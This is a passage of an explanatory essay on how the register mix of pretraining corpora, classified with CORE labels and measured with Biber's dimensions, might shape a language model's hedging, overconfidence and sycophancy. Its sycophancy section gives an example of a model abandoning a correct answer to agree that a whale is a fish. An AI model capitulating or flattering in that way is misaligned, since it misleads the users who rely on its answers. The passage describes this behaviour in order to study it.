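# The Register Composition of Pretraining Corpora and Its Effects on Language Model Behavior

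## How pretraining text could affect the way a model speaks

A pretraining corpus is the very large body of text, most of it from the web, on which developers first train a large language model. Its register composition is the share of its text that belongs to each register, a variety of writing tied to a situation of use, such as advertising, forum discussion, encyclopedia prose or instructions. Linguists have studied registers for decades, but research on registers in pretraining data is recent. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) were by their own account the first to select pretraining text by register, which they did to study the effect on test scores. A further question is whether the mix of registers also affects how much a finished model hedges, how sure it sounds and how easily it gives way to the person using it.

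### Tokens, corpora and mixtures

A language model works with tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, digits and punctuation marks. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training, and it has about 250,000 entries for the larger models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 0.7 for one chance in two and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training lowers the average penalty over trillions of tokens.

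The K2-Horizon developers describe each token as "a label for the context before it". A page containing the sum 2+2=5 has one bad label, but the tokens around the error are still good ones. Words that express a writer's degree of certainty, such as "perhaps" in a forum post or "guaranteed" on a sales page, are also labels, and the penalty applies to them exactly as it applies to the writer's facts.

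The Allen Institute for AI released the training data for its Olmo 3 models along with the models themselves, so it is possible to see where the tokens come from. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used rules to filter out spam, adult sites, repetitive pages and languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. They then used a classifier to score each page for quality. Its training examples of good text included chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so the score probably favors some ways of writing over others, regardless of topic.

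Developers then choose a data mixture, the proportions in which they sample the different kinds of text. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, write it as a list of weights k₁ to kₙ, none negative, that add up to one. If P₁ to Pₙ are the distributions of text in the n parts of the corpus, the model trains on

P = k₁P₁ + k₂P₂ + … + kₙPₙ,

a weighted average of its sources. In the main Olmo 3 mixture, Common Crawl has 76.1% of the tokens, scientific PDFs 13.6%, code from GitHub 6.9% and Wikipedia with its sister project Wikibooks 0.04%. Within the web pages, Ettinger and colleagues also set weights for 24 topics, such as politics or science and technology. They "only partition by topic, not format", which means that a physics lesson and a quarrel about physics can land in the same bin.

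Some pretraining text now comes from language models rather than people, including about 10 trillion of the tokens behind *K2-Horizon*. Part of that material answers prompts that ask for one of 58 genres, such as legal memoranda, lesson plans and documentary scripts, so the developers in effect chose the register of billions of tokens. By contrast, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a reasoning model, describes training on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text and trying to keep AI-generated pages out.

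### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions, because the web also contains lists of questions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a base model can already serve as a rough assistant if its input looks like a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant. In one early case, researchers put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request, and the model continued the pattern.

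Most developers now add a phase called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any intermediate phase that is shorter than pretraining, longer than post-training, and richer in specialized or instruction-like text. Olmo 3's mid-training phase uses 100 billion tokens, of which about 6% are instruction data, about 8% are worked reasoning, and another 6% are question-and-answer items generated from Reddit. The K2-Horizon team draws no firm line between mid-training and post-training data. Many models called "base models" have therefore already been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text, and a researcher who tests one cannot attribute how it speaks to web pages alone.

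Post-training comes last, usually in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on sample requests paired with good responses, still by predicting tokens. In preference optimization, it trains on pairs of responses to the same request, which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a checker or a learned scorer grades them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Olmo 3 follows this order. For the largest K2-Horizon model, developers instead trained five specialist copies by reinforcement learning, merged them, and finished with SFT.

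Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the Olmo 3 developers used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for the middle phases and 45 billion for post-training, so post-training made up less than 1% of the total. That share doesn't directly measure its influence, because post-training acts directly on the assistant's replies and no later stage undoes it.

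### Hedging, overconfidence and sycophancy

Hedging is wording that weakens a writer's commitment to a claim. If a user asks whether a cast-iron pan can go in the dishwasher, a model might reply, "It's usually better to wash it by hand, though some coated pans may be fine." The hedges are "usually" and "may". Hedging isn't a fault in itself, and both hedges are probably appropriate here. Words that strengthen commitment, such as "definitely" and "of course", are called boosters.

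Overconfidence is expressed confidence that exceeds accuracy, and calibration is the match between the two. For example, a user might ask when a small town's library opened, and the model might answer, "It opened in 1911," when the true year is 1926. One such error is little evidence of overconfidence. But if the model answers a hundred similar questions in the same flat tone and gets forty right, it expresses more confidence than its accuracy supports. Counting boosters (words like "definitely") would miss this problem, because the library answer contains none.

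*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as the tendency to flatter and affirm the user, even when the user is wrong. For example, a user asks whether a whale is a fish, and the model answers that it is a mammal. The user writes, "I'm fairly sure it's a fish," and the model replies, "You're right, I apologize for the mistake." Abandoning an answer like this is capitulation. Deference is moving toward an opinion that the user states at the outset. Praising a bad poem is also sycophancy.

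The three behaviors can vary independently, so something that influences one may not affect the others. For example, a model may hedge every sentence and still give in at the first objection, or it may state falsehoods without hedging and refuse to correct them when challenged.

### The question, and two ways to guess the answer

Two corpora could be the same size and cover the same topics in the same proportions, but one could have more sales copy and less forum talk. On a product page, a camera "delivers stunning images in any light". On a forum, an owner of the same camera writes that the autofocus seems slow indoors, though it could be the lens, and somebody replies that it's the camera. If developers trained one model on each corpus and then gave both the same post-training, would the two models hedge, assert or agree differently?

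Even the direction of an effect is hard to predict. Sales copy is assertive and flattering, so more of it might produce a model that overclaims and flatters. But forum text also contains confident errors, along with hedging and a lot of blunt disagreement. Removing it might make a model both hedge less and disagree less.

One intuition is that a model ends up with the average tone of its training text. The formula for a mixture seems to support this, since the training distribution is a weighted average of its sources. If sales pages get twice the weight, the model trains on twice as many of their confident, cheerful sentences. Chen, Miao and their coauthors similarly think the mixture can affect later alignment work because it determines "which domains, styles, and interaction patterns" a model is mainly exposed to in pretraining.

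The other intuition starts from the fact that a model predicts each token from the text before it. The best prediction is more sales copy after the opening of a product page and a reply after a forum post, so a model that has learned both need not blend them. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic develop a version of this idea, which they credit to several earlier writers. They compare a pretrained model to an author who can write many characters, and hold that post-training refines one of these, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine what users see. If that is right, extra sales pages might make a model better at writing sales pages without changing the Assistant.

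I̶t̶ is tempting to declare the second intuition the winner, because it describes the mechanism and the first only describes an average.

But a conversation with an AI assistant resembles several kinds of web text (forum answers, help pages, customer-service chats, interviews) and is identical to none of them. What a model predicts there may depend on which of these it has seen most, in which case their shares would matter after all. This possibility needs a more formal argument. Marks and colleagues themselves report a small sign of spillover. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as people do when they write about people. The example makes it likely that pretraining text affects the assistant's wording, but it is not evidence about whether the *proportions* of that text make a difference.

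### Why any effect would be unplanned

Developers choose mixtures mainly by benchmark scores or by how well a model predicts text held back from training. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method behind Olmo 3 in *Olmix*. They train many small models on different mixtures, fit equations that predict each model's performance from the proportions in its mixture, and pick the mixture with the best predicted average. In their experiments, that average covers 52 tasks in mathematics, code and commonsense question answering. The Olmo 3 team also checked how well its models predict real chatbot conversations, but this doesn't measure whether the models' own replies are too confident or too agreeable.

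The K2-Horizon team compared three candidate mixtures on 13 benchmarks. The mixture heaviest in SFT-style data did best in trials with small models, but predictions for a model of about 31 billion parameters reversed the order, with the mixture heaviest in web text ahead by about two points (57.4 to 55.1). The team chose that mixture, which raised the share of web text from 23.0% to 36.8%. If register shares affect how a model speaks at all, one would expect a change of that size to show it, but none of the benchmarks tests hedging or sycophancy. The closest, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

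A reasonable defense of this practice is that post-training is responsible for how a model speaks. Microsoft AI says that pre- and mid-training "do not specify how the model should behave". That surely describes what developers intend. It would also describe the outcome if post-training reliably replaced whatever habits the model had learned from earlier text, but whether it does is an empirical question.

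### What kinds of evidence exist

Researchers can establish what kinds of text a model was trained on by labeling documents by register or counting hedges and boosters. Exposure to a kind of text is necessary for it to affect the model, but doesn't guarantee an effect.

Researchers can run training experiments, or ablations, in which they train models the same way except for one ingredient. Myntti and colleagues trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens each, most of them on a single register, with the same architecture and settings throughout. This design can show that register causes a difference, but only in what the experimenters measure. Myntti and colleagues measured performance on benchmarks such as science exam questions and sentence completion.

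Finally, researchers can test one model at successive stages of its training. Yang and colleagues did so with three sycophancy tests on three model families whose developers had published the intermediate versions. This method shows whether a behavior is present before preference optimization begins. Identifying the text responsible is harder, because the data, format and training objective can all change between stages.

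## What a register is and how it differs from topic, genre and quality

To train a model on a single register, as Myntti and colleagues did, researchers first have to decide which register each page belongs to. Most take their definition of register from corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of real texts. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad define a register by its situation of use, which includes people's purposes. They describe a register in three parts: the situation, the linguistic features that are common in it, and the function that connects them, or why those features suit that situation.

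### Situation, features and function

Biber and Conrad give the example of a group of friends talking on the way to a restaurant. The friends are together, they all speak, and they mostly discuss their own lives or what they see around them. Their talk is full of questions and the pronouns "I", "we" and "you", because people who address each other need words for each other and want answers. A news reporter writes for no particular reader and usually leaves personal feelings out, so news reports have few questions and few of these pronouns.

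In this theory, the situation gives rise to the linguistic features: as Biber and Conrad point out, people use pronouns and questions because they are having a conversation. A language model, by contrast, gets the words without the situation in pretraining, so anything it learns about situations has to come from the features.

Registers nearly always differ by degree. In *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation*, Biber (2012) compared how often English speakers drop the optional "that" in sentences like "I thought (that) you left". In samples of 1,000 such clauses per register, people dropped it 86% of the time in conversation and 6% in academic writing. Pooling the two samples would give a rate of 46%, which is typical of neither. Biber claims more generally that the averages of a mixed corpus do not accurately describe any register in it. I think this counts a little against the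 intuition that a model ends up with the average tone of its training text, because there may be hardly any text with that tone to imitate.

The linguist Michael Halliday divided the situation in which language is used into three parts. Field is what is going on, including the topic. Tenor is the relationship between the participants, such as doctor and patient or two strangers. Mode is the channel (speech or writing, prepared or not) and the role language plays in the event. Tenor is probably the most relevant to sycophancy, since flattery and deference are ways of treating another participant.

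Registers can be broad or narrow. Academic prose is a register, and so are research articles, medical research articles and the methods sections of experimental medical articles. Biber and Conrad hold that no level of detail is the correct one and that the choice depends on the study's aims. A corpus therefore has a different register composition at each level, and two teams can report different register shares for the same corpus without either being wrong.

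### Topic, genre, style, dialect, format and quality

Texts on the same topic can differ in register. The leaflet in a box of blood-pressure pills might contain the sentence, "Avoid alcohol, as this medicine may cause dizziness." A patient on a forum might write, "One glass of wine on these and the room was spinning, did anyone else get that?" Both give roughly the same fact, but the manufacturer is warning a stranger, while the patient wants to hear from other patients, which explains the pronouns and the question. A leaflet for a hay fever spray has a different topic but the same register as the first leaflet. Topic and register aren't fully independent, because some registers keep to certain topics, as recipes do to food. When the Olmo 3 developers set weights for 24 topics, they probably also changed the share of each register, without choosing those shares directly.

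Genre, in Biber and Conrad's usage, concerns the conventions that structure a complete text, which may appear only once, often at the beginning or end. A letter of complaint, for example, opens with "Dear Sir or Madam" and closes with "Yours faithfully". If the customer pastes only the middle paragraphs into a web form, those conventions are lost, but the register is much the same because the grievances and requests run throughout. Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, note that earlier work on web texts often uses "genre" and "register" interchangeably, so a dataset with "genre" labels may well contain registers in Biber's sense.

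Two novelists might describe the same rainy street, one in short, plain sentences and the other in long, winding ones. Both are writing fiction for readers they will never meet, so they share a register but differ in style, which Biber and Conrad attribute to the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period. Dialect depends on who is speaking. A British repair manual has "spanner" where an American one has "wrench", but both are instructions and share a register. Language teachers often use "register" to mean degree of formality, a narrower meaning than Biber and Conrad's.

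Format is harder to distinguish from register. It means the kind of web page, such as a tutorial or comment section, and it usually coincides with register. But two tutorials on building a shed can differ in register if one is a list of numbered commands and the other tells how the author's weekend project went wrong. Only the first has the linguistic features of instructions.

In data filtering, quality means how useful somebody expects a document to be for training, not what kind of situation it belongs to. Myntti and colleagues observe that the result is often just a decision to keep or discard the document. For example, one sales page for a tent gives the weight, fabric and price accurately, and another repeats "best tent cheap tent" forty times. Both are advertising, but a filter would probably keep only the accurate one. Filters can still change the register composition of a corpus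 if pages in some registers tend to score lower. Because cleaning might have affected some registers more than others, Myntti and colleagues trained on a less thoroughly cleaned version of their source corpus, even though the cleaned version gives slightly better models.

### The CORE labels and four broad registers

Biber and Conrad's definition doesn't include a list of registers. For web text, the Turku researchers who label training corpora take theirs from the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), a collection of about 48,000 pages that linguists found by searching Google for very common three-word sequences. The CORE team developed its categories from the pages it collected. Earlier researchers had mostly chosen their categories first and then looked for matching pages, and classifiers trained on those collections did poorly on the open web. The original CORE scheme has eight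 main registers and nearly 50 subregisters. Henriksson and colleagues use an adapted version with nine main registers and 16 subregisters, which leaves out the rare and poorly defined categories.

The *Web register annotation guidelines* from TurkuNLP, the University of Turku research group that maintains the adapted scheme, are a checklist for human annotators. Annotators check whether a page is machine-translated, lyrical, originally spoken, or a discussion among several participants. The rest of the checklist covers the page's purpose, which may be to report events, give instructions, inform, express opinions, or use facts to persuade.

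Four broad registers are easier to use than 25 labels when studying the style of a model's output. People use persuasive text to sell or argue, interactional text to communicate with each other, expository text to inform or explain, and procedural text to give instructions.

| Broad register | CORE labels | Typical pages | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | Informational Persuasion, part of Opinion | Product pages, editorials, sermons | A lukewarm review judges a product without promoting it |
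| Interactional | Interactive Discussion, part of Spoken | Forum threads, interviews | A formal speech is Spoken but has one speaker |
| Expository | Informational Description | Encyclopedia and research articles, FAQs | Legal terms bind the reader more than they explain |
| Procedural | How-to-Instructions | Recipes, repair guides | Advice rests on opinion, so it belongs to Opinion |

Opinion causes the most trouble. It includes reviews, opinion blogs, advice and sermons, which probably differ a good deal in how certain their writers sound. A reviewer may write that a blender "seems a bit loud", but preachers rarely hedge about salvation. An experimenter who doubled the share of Opinion would double both the hedged and the confident writing, and couldn't tell from the label which had mattered. The border with Informational Persuasion is also odd. TurkuNLP puts an amateur's opinion blog under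 Opinion and a professional's editorial under Informational Persuasion, next to hotel advertisements, so two columns in favor of the same bus lane can get different main registers because of who wrote them.

The four broad registers leave out Narrative, which covers news, sports reports, personal blogs and fiction. Henriksson, Hellström and Laippala (2025), in *Analyzing register variation in web texts through automatic segmentation*, label 36% of CORE pages as Narrative alone, more than any other register. The four also leave out lyrical text (songs and poems) and machine-translated text. Lyrical text makes up only about 1%, and the machine-translated category describes how a text was produced and indicates little about its purpose.

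### Hybrid documents and hard cases

A hybrid document belongs to two or more registers at once. Sometimes the registers appear in separate parts of the page. Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues give the example of a Swedish blog post whose author recalls eating scrambled eggs before going berry-picking, remarks that smoked pork is much better than flabby bacon, and then lists the ingredients and steps. In other hybrids, the purposes are mixed throughout the text, as when a blogger tells a story and comments on it in the same sentences.

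Annotation schemes differ in how they treat texts that blend two genres and texts that contain one genre followed by another. The *X-GENRE Annotation Guidelines* describe a simpler scheme with nine categories and reserve the secondary label for texts with two intertwined genres, such as an informational text with some promotion in it. A news text followed by a forum doesn't qualify. In the CORE scheme, both kinds can count as hybrids.

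How common hybrids are depends on how they are counted. In the English CORE, four crowd workers labeled each page, and a register needed at least two votes to be assigned. A page split evenly between two registers received both labels, and a page with four different votes received none. About 12% of the pages are hybrids at the level of main registers, while Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues cite estimates of up to 25% for the web. Every hybrid in the English CORE is therefore a page on which the annotators disagreed. Some of these pages do have two purposes, but others may just be hard to interpret.

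A blogger who gets a free bookcase might write a sponsored review that praises it, links to the shop and ends with eight assembly steps. The steps are How-to-Instructions. The praise is a review, though Informational Persuasion fits better if the page reads as an attempt to sell. TurkuNLP lets annotators look at the original website but tells them to decide from the text, so an undisclosed payment doesn't affect the label. By Biber and Conrad's definition it should, because the payment is part of the situation. For research on language models, the text-based label may be more useful, since an undisclosed payment isn't in the model's training text either.

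Suppose somebody asks on a forum how to reset a router, and the top reply is a twelve-step tutorial. The page is classified as Interactive Discussion, because TurkuNLP includes question-and-answer forums in that register. Henriksson, Hellström and Laippala describe Interactive Discussion and Spoken as containers that are defined mainly by the mode of communication and can hold stories, opinions or instructions. If a crawler had saved only the top reply, the same twelve steps would count as How-to-Instructions.

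Conversely, a good deal of interactional text appears on pages with other labels, because reader comments under a news article, for example, don't make the page a discussion. When the same three researchers used a classifier to split CORE pages wherever the register seemed to change, the share of pure Interactive Discussion rose from 7.6% of whole pages to 11.0% of segments.

TurkuNLP labels any text with more than 50% spoken quotes as Spoken, so the transcript of a sales call gets that label. In terms of the four broad registers, the transcript is both interactional and persuasive. An annotator could reasonably add Informational Persuasion as a second label, but if they use only Spoken, the annotation doesn't record the sales purpose. A radio advertisement read by one person would also be Spoken, even though it involves no interaction.

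### Categories or a continuous space

So many awkward cases give some reason to doubt that registers are categories. In *Reconceptualizing register in a continuous situational space*, Biber, Egbert and Keller (2020) argue that linguists treat registers inconsistently, measuring their features in numbers but describing their situations in all-or-nothing terms, such as interactive or not interactive. They put the situation on numerical scales too. Using a corpus of web documents, they look for situational characteristics that rise and fall together and treat each such set as a dimension. Every text then has a position in the space these dimensions form, and a register is a region of that space, which may be compact or spread out.

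They keep the word "register" for categories that a culture recognizes, and describe those categories in continuous terms. They also consider that some texts may belong to no recognized register. To cover these, they propose "situational text types", groups of texts with statistically similar situations, whether or not those groups have names.

The main argument for the continuous view is that texts with the same label differ a lot. Gracheva (2023) notes that registers vary across texts and even within one text, and that finer differences in situation explain some linguistic variation that the register categories miss. Labels also depend on the classification scheme. A personal blog that tells a story is Narrative in CORE but becomes Opinion/Argumentation when CORE's labels are converted to X-GENRE's. Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues object that such stories typically don't express opinions.

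About 1% of pages in CORE have no register label, as do 2.5% in the English part of a much larger web corpus described in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), where a classifier assigned the labels. These low figures overstate how well the categories fit, because many pages fit no subregister and get only a broad label such as Narrative or Informational Description.

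Register categories are worth keeping partly because trained annotators agree on them fairly often. Agreement was 80% on Finnish pages, 78% on French and 84% on Swedish. It was lower among the crowd workers who labeled the English CORE, where at least three of the four workers per text agreed on 69% of texts. The categories are also convenient for experiments, because a developer who wants to double the share of one kind of text has to be able to identify it.

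Some of the blur between registers may come from treating a whole web page as one text. After Henriksson, Hellström and Laippala split their pages, a classifier's score rose from 0.78 to 0.84 for How-to-Instructions and from 0.84 to 0.89 for Informational Description, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but fell from 0.91 to 0.87 for Interactive Discussion. Splitting can't help when registers are mixed throughout a page, however, and about 74% of the pages stayed whole. The researchers had also already removed some 8,300 pages with doubtful labels, including many hybrids, so the remaining pages were those that fit the categories best.

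I'd use both register labels and direct measurements of the text. Labels are good enough for deciding what goes into a training mixture. But two forum threads with the same label may contain very different amounts of hedging, so finding out how much hedging a model was trained on also requires measuring it in the text.

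## Measuring register by counting linguistic features

Linguists measure registers by counting features such as pronouns, contractions and relative clauses. A single count is hard to interpret, because a page with no contractions might be a legal notice or a recipe. Biber therefore analyzed 67 features together in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988), using a method called multi-dimensional analysis.

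### From counts to a score

A program first tags each word with its part of speech, and rules then find features such as second-person pronouns and the dropped "that" in "I thought you left". The researcher counts each feature and converts the count to a rate per 1,000 words, so that long and short texts are comparable. For example, 18 contractions in a 400-word forum reply give a rate of 45.

The next step is factor analysis, a statistical procedure that finds groups of features, called factors, that rise and fall together across many texts. If texts with many contractions also tend to have many questions and few nouns, the procedure puts all three features on one factor. Each feature gets a loading, a number that shows how closely it follows the factor, with a minus sign if it falls when the others rise. The procedure does not use the register labels. Biber ran it on about 960,000 words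 of English from 23 registers.

The researcher then names the factors. In *Textual dimensions in speech and writing* (1988, online 2012), Biber assumes that features occur together because they share a communicative function. Contractions and questions, for example, both suit people who are talking with no time to plan. A factor named for its shared function is called a dimension. Naming is the least mechanical part of the method, and a name may fit some of a factor's features better than others.

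Finally, the researcher scores each text. For each feature, let x be its rate in the text, m its average rate in the reference corpus, and s its standard deviation there. The standardized count is

z = (x − m) / s,

and the text's score on a dimension is

D = (sum of z over the features of the positive pole) − (sum of z over the features of the negative pole).

Without standardization, nouns would dominate the score, because a text may have 200 of them per 1,000 words and only one or two hedges. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that weights each feature by its loading. Most studies of model output score their texts on Biber's original dimensions instead of repeating the factor analysis.

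### Biber's six dimensions

| Dimension | Some of its features |
|---|---|
| 1. Involved versus informational production | Contractions, "I" and "you", questions; against nouns, prepositions, long words |
| 2. Narrative versus non-narrative discourse | Past tense, third-person pronouns |
| 3. Explicit versus situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses with "who" or "which"; against adverbs of time and place |
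| 4. Overt expression of persuasion | "Will", "should", "if" clauses, infinitives |
| 5. Abstract versus non-abstract information | Passives, linking words such as "however" |
| 6. On-line elaboration of information | "That" clauses after verbs, demonstratives |

The first dimension separates talk from dense writing. Its positive pole includes present-tense verbs and "private" verbs, which report thoughts and feelings ("think", "know"). A 2004 lecture slide from the National University of Singapore shows the scores of Biber's registers: about 35 for face-to-face conversation, about 20 for personal letters, just below zero for general fiction, about −15 for academic prose, and lower still for official documents.

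Hedges are on the positive pole of Dimension 1, along with two kinds of booster, emphatics and amplifiers. People use more hedges and boosters in conversation, which makes sense if both express personal involvement. The Dimension 1 score therefore cannot distinguish a cautious speaker from an overconfident one. If a forum user changes "it's sort of broken" to "it's really broken", an emphatic replaces a hedge, and the score may barely change. The verbs "seem" and "appear", which writers often use to hedge, aren't on this dimension. Nieth and colleagues list them under a seventh factor, which they leave out of their analysis.

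Dimension 4 is also narrower than its name suggests. Besides the features in the table, it includes "suasive" verbs, such as "recommend" and "demand", and split auxiliaries ("will probably need"). These features are ways of telling people what to do or what will happen. Instructions can therefore contain many of them, as in "If the paint cracks, you should sand it, and you will need to start again", while an advertisement such as "Stunning images in any light. Built for life." has none. Dimension 4 alone would therefore give a developer a poor estimate of the share of persuasive text in a corpus.

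### A worked example

Suppose a forum reply begins, "I think it's the thermostat. You'd hear it click if it was working," and an encyclopedia paragraph begins, "A thermostat is a device for the regulation of temperature in a heating system." Each continues in its own style for 400 words. The table shows their scores on five features of Dimension 1. All the numbers are invented, including the averages and standard deviations.

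| Feature (invented rates per 1,000 words) | Pole | Average | Standard deviation | Forum rate | Forum z | Encyclopedia rate | Encyclopedia z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private verbs | + | 18 | 10 | 33 | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Contractions | + | 15 | 20 | 45 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Second-person pronouns | + | 10 | 10 | 30 | 2.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Nouns | − | 180 | 40 | 140 | −1.0 | 260 | 2.0 |
| Prepositions | − | 110 | 20 | 90 | −1.0 | 140 | 1.5 |

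For the forum reply, the positive features add up to 5.0 and the negative ones to −2.0, so the score is 5.0 − (−2.0) = 7.0. For the encyclopedia paragraph, the sums are −3.25 and 3.5, so the score is −6.75. The forum reply gains two points from having few nouns and prepositions, which readers would be unlikely to notice. These scores use only five features, so they are not comparable to the score of 35 for conversation, which uses the full set.

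### How well register predicts grammar

In a 2012 paper on register and linguistic variation, Biber reports how much of the variation in linguistic features is explained by register, using 723 conversations and 429 research articles. Adjectives placed before nouns are about three and a half times as frequent in the articles, and register accounts for 84% of the variation between texts in their use. Register accounts for 66% of the variation in "that" clauses after verbs, which are about four times as frequent in conversation, but only 13% of the variation in "to" clauses after verbs. Conversations and research articles are very distant registers, so the same features would probably be less useful for distinguishing, say, a review from an advice column.

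Biber also warns against confusing preference with frequency, and gives the English genitive as an example. A speaker can say "the company's profits" or "the profits of the company". Speakers prefer the form with *'s* more than writers do, but use it less often because they use far fewer genitives of either kind. In one comparison, the form made up 59.6% of genitives in a spoken corpus and 36.2% in a written one. Yet it occurs about 800 times per million words in conversation, compared with 2,300 in academic writing and 9,000 in newspapers.

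The same confusion could arise with pretraining text. If forum users hedge a large proportion of their claims but make few claims, their posts may still contain relatively few hedges per million tokens. It is unclear whether the proportion of claims hedged or the number of hedges per million tokens would influence a model more, so a study should report both.

### Scoring text that models write

Because the method needs only text, researchers can apply it to a model's output as easily as to a corpus. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) used 66 of Biber's features to compare model and human writing. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, podcast transcripts and film scripts. They gave a model the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and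 compared the result with the second, human-written passage. After they removed texts for which any model had refused or given an unusable answer, 8,290 remained.

The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Llama 3. The Llama models came in two sizes, each with a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to follow requests. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, dances around the ring") at 5.3 times the human rate, nominalizations (such as "destruction" for "destroy") at 2.1 times the human rate, and passives without a stated agent at about half the human rate. The instruction-tuned Llama models also overused participial clauses and nominalizations. The Llama base models used most features at close to human rates, and larger models were no closer to human rates than smaller ones.

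Classifiers could still distinguish base models' text from human text. A simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature did so with about 75% accuracy, compared with 93–98% for the other models. A classifier that also uses combinations of features typically reached 93–98% for all the models. Base models thus seem to use each feature at roughly the human rate but combine the features differently than people do.

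Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a similar design and a corpus of contemporary British English to score 16 models on Biber's six dimensions. They also measured the drift within human texts and found that the second part scored on average 1.5 points lower on Dimension 1 than the first, so a model's continuation that is slightly more informational than its prompt may only match this drift. They divided each model's average shift by the standard error of the human drift. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts, with an overall shift comparable to the drift between their two parts. Most models shifted toward informational production and explicit reference.

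When Nieth and colleagues asked seven instruction-tuned models to write everyday conversations, all seven produced dialogue that was less involved than recordings of real people. On Dimension 4, human how-to articles and stories tended to score higher than the models' versions. Even simpler counts show the shift. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with a model's help had 50% fewer pronouns and 14% more nouns than essays people wrote alone.

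Reinhart and colleagues found that both GPT-4o models used downtoners, such as "barely" and "nearly", more often than people did, while all the Llama models, including the base models, used them less often. The general shift toward dense prose evidently doesn't determine how often models use each small word, so it doesn't establish that they hedge less. Hedges and boosters need to be counted separately.

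### What the difference implies about post-training

A Llama base model and its instruction-tuned version share the same pretraining, so if only the tuned version writes in a dense, noun-heavy style, the pretraining mixture cannot be the whole cause. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning introduces the style. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that an assistant's tone is the average tone of its pretraining text.

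Some of the gap between base and instruction-tuned models may come from how these studies prompt them. A base model continues a passage that already has the right style, while an instruction-tuned model receives the passage as part of a request. Milička and colleagues found that the prompt can change a model's style a lot without any further training. When they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that ChatGPT used, its style moved closer to GPT-4's and away from its own style with a short prompt.

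Nieth and colleagues object that a sample passage lets a model copy a register without having to infer it from the situation. They instead described the situation in words, such as the speakers' ages and topics, and asked for a text. They then compared whole distributions of the 67 features with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. With h and h′ standing for human texts, g and g′ for generated ones, and k for a function that is large when two texts have similar features, it is

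MMD² = average k(h, h′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 × average k(h, g).

If the human and generated texts have the same distribution, the terms cancel and the result is near zero. In all five registers, every model's texts were further from the human texts than two samples of human texts were from each other. Adding one to three human examples to the prompt usually reduced the distance only slightly. The mismatch therefore extends beyond Reinhart's prompts, but Nieth and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results cannot confirm that the tuning caused it.

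In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted features that make sentences hard to read, such as rare word pairs and nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"). Their method is related to Biber's, but the features are different. To see which wordings a model had chosen over an alternative, they translated its sentences into Japanese and back, and checked which features became rarer. The drop in rare word pairs was larger for Olmo 3's instruction-tuned model than for its base model, and larger still for its reasoning model. Translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording no matter who wrote the original, so the increase across the three models is more informative than the size of the drop in any one of them.

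Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code rewards brevity even when it makes text harder to read. To test this, they fine-tuned a language model with a penalty on length. The model learned to prefer the shorter of two equivalent constructions, even among constructions that were not in the training. Post-training can therefore change a model's style without examples of the new style. The style isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of these difficult features.

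Pretraining could still contribute. None of these studies compares two models with different pretraining mixtures and the same post-training. A mixture with more conversation might make an assistant's writing less dense after the same tuning, or it might make no difference. Milička and colleagues' Czech results hint slightly that exposure matters. Most models are trained mainly on English, with very little Czech, and the best model in Czech had an overall shift of nearly 40 times the human standard error, about as large as the worst in English. This comparison is between languages rather than registers, though, and post-training data are mostly English too. The Czech analysis also used eight dimensions instead of six, which by itself tends to increase the total.

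### Where the counts go wrong

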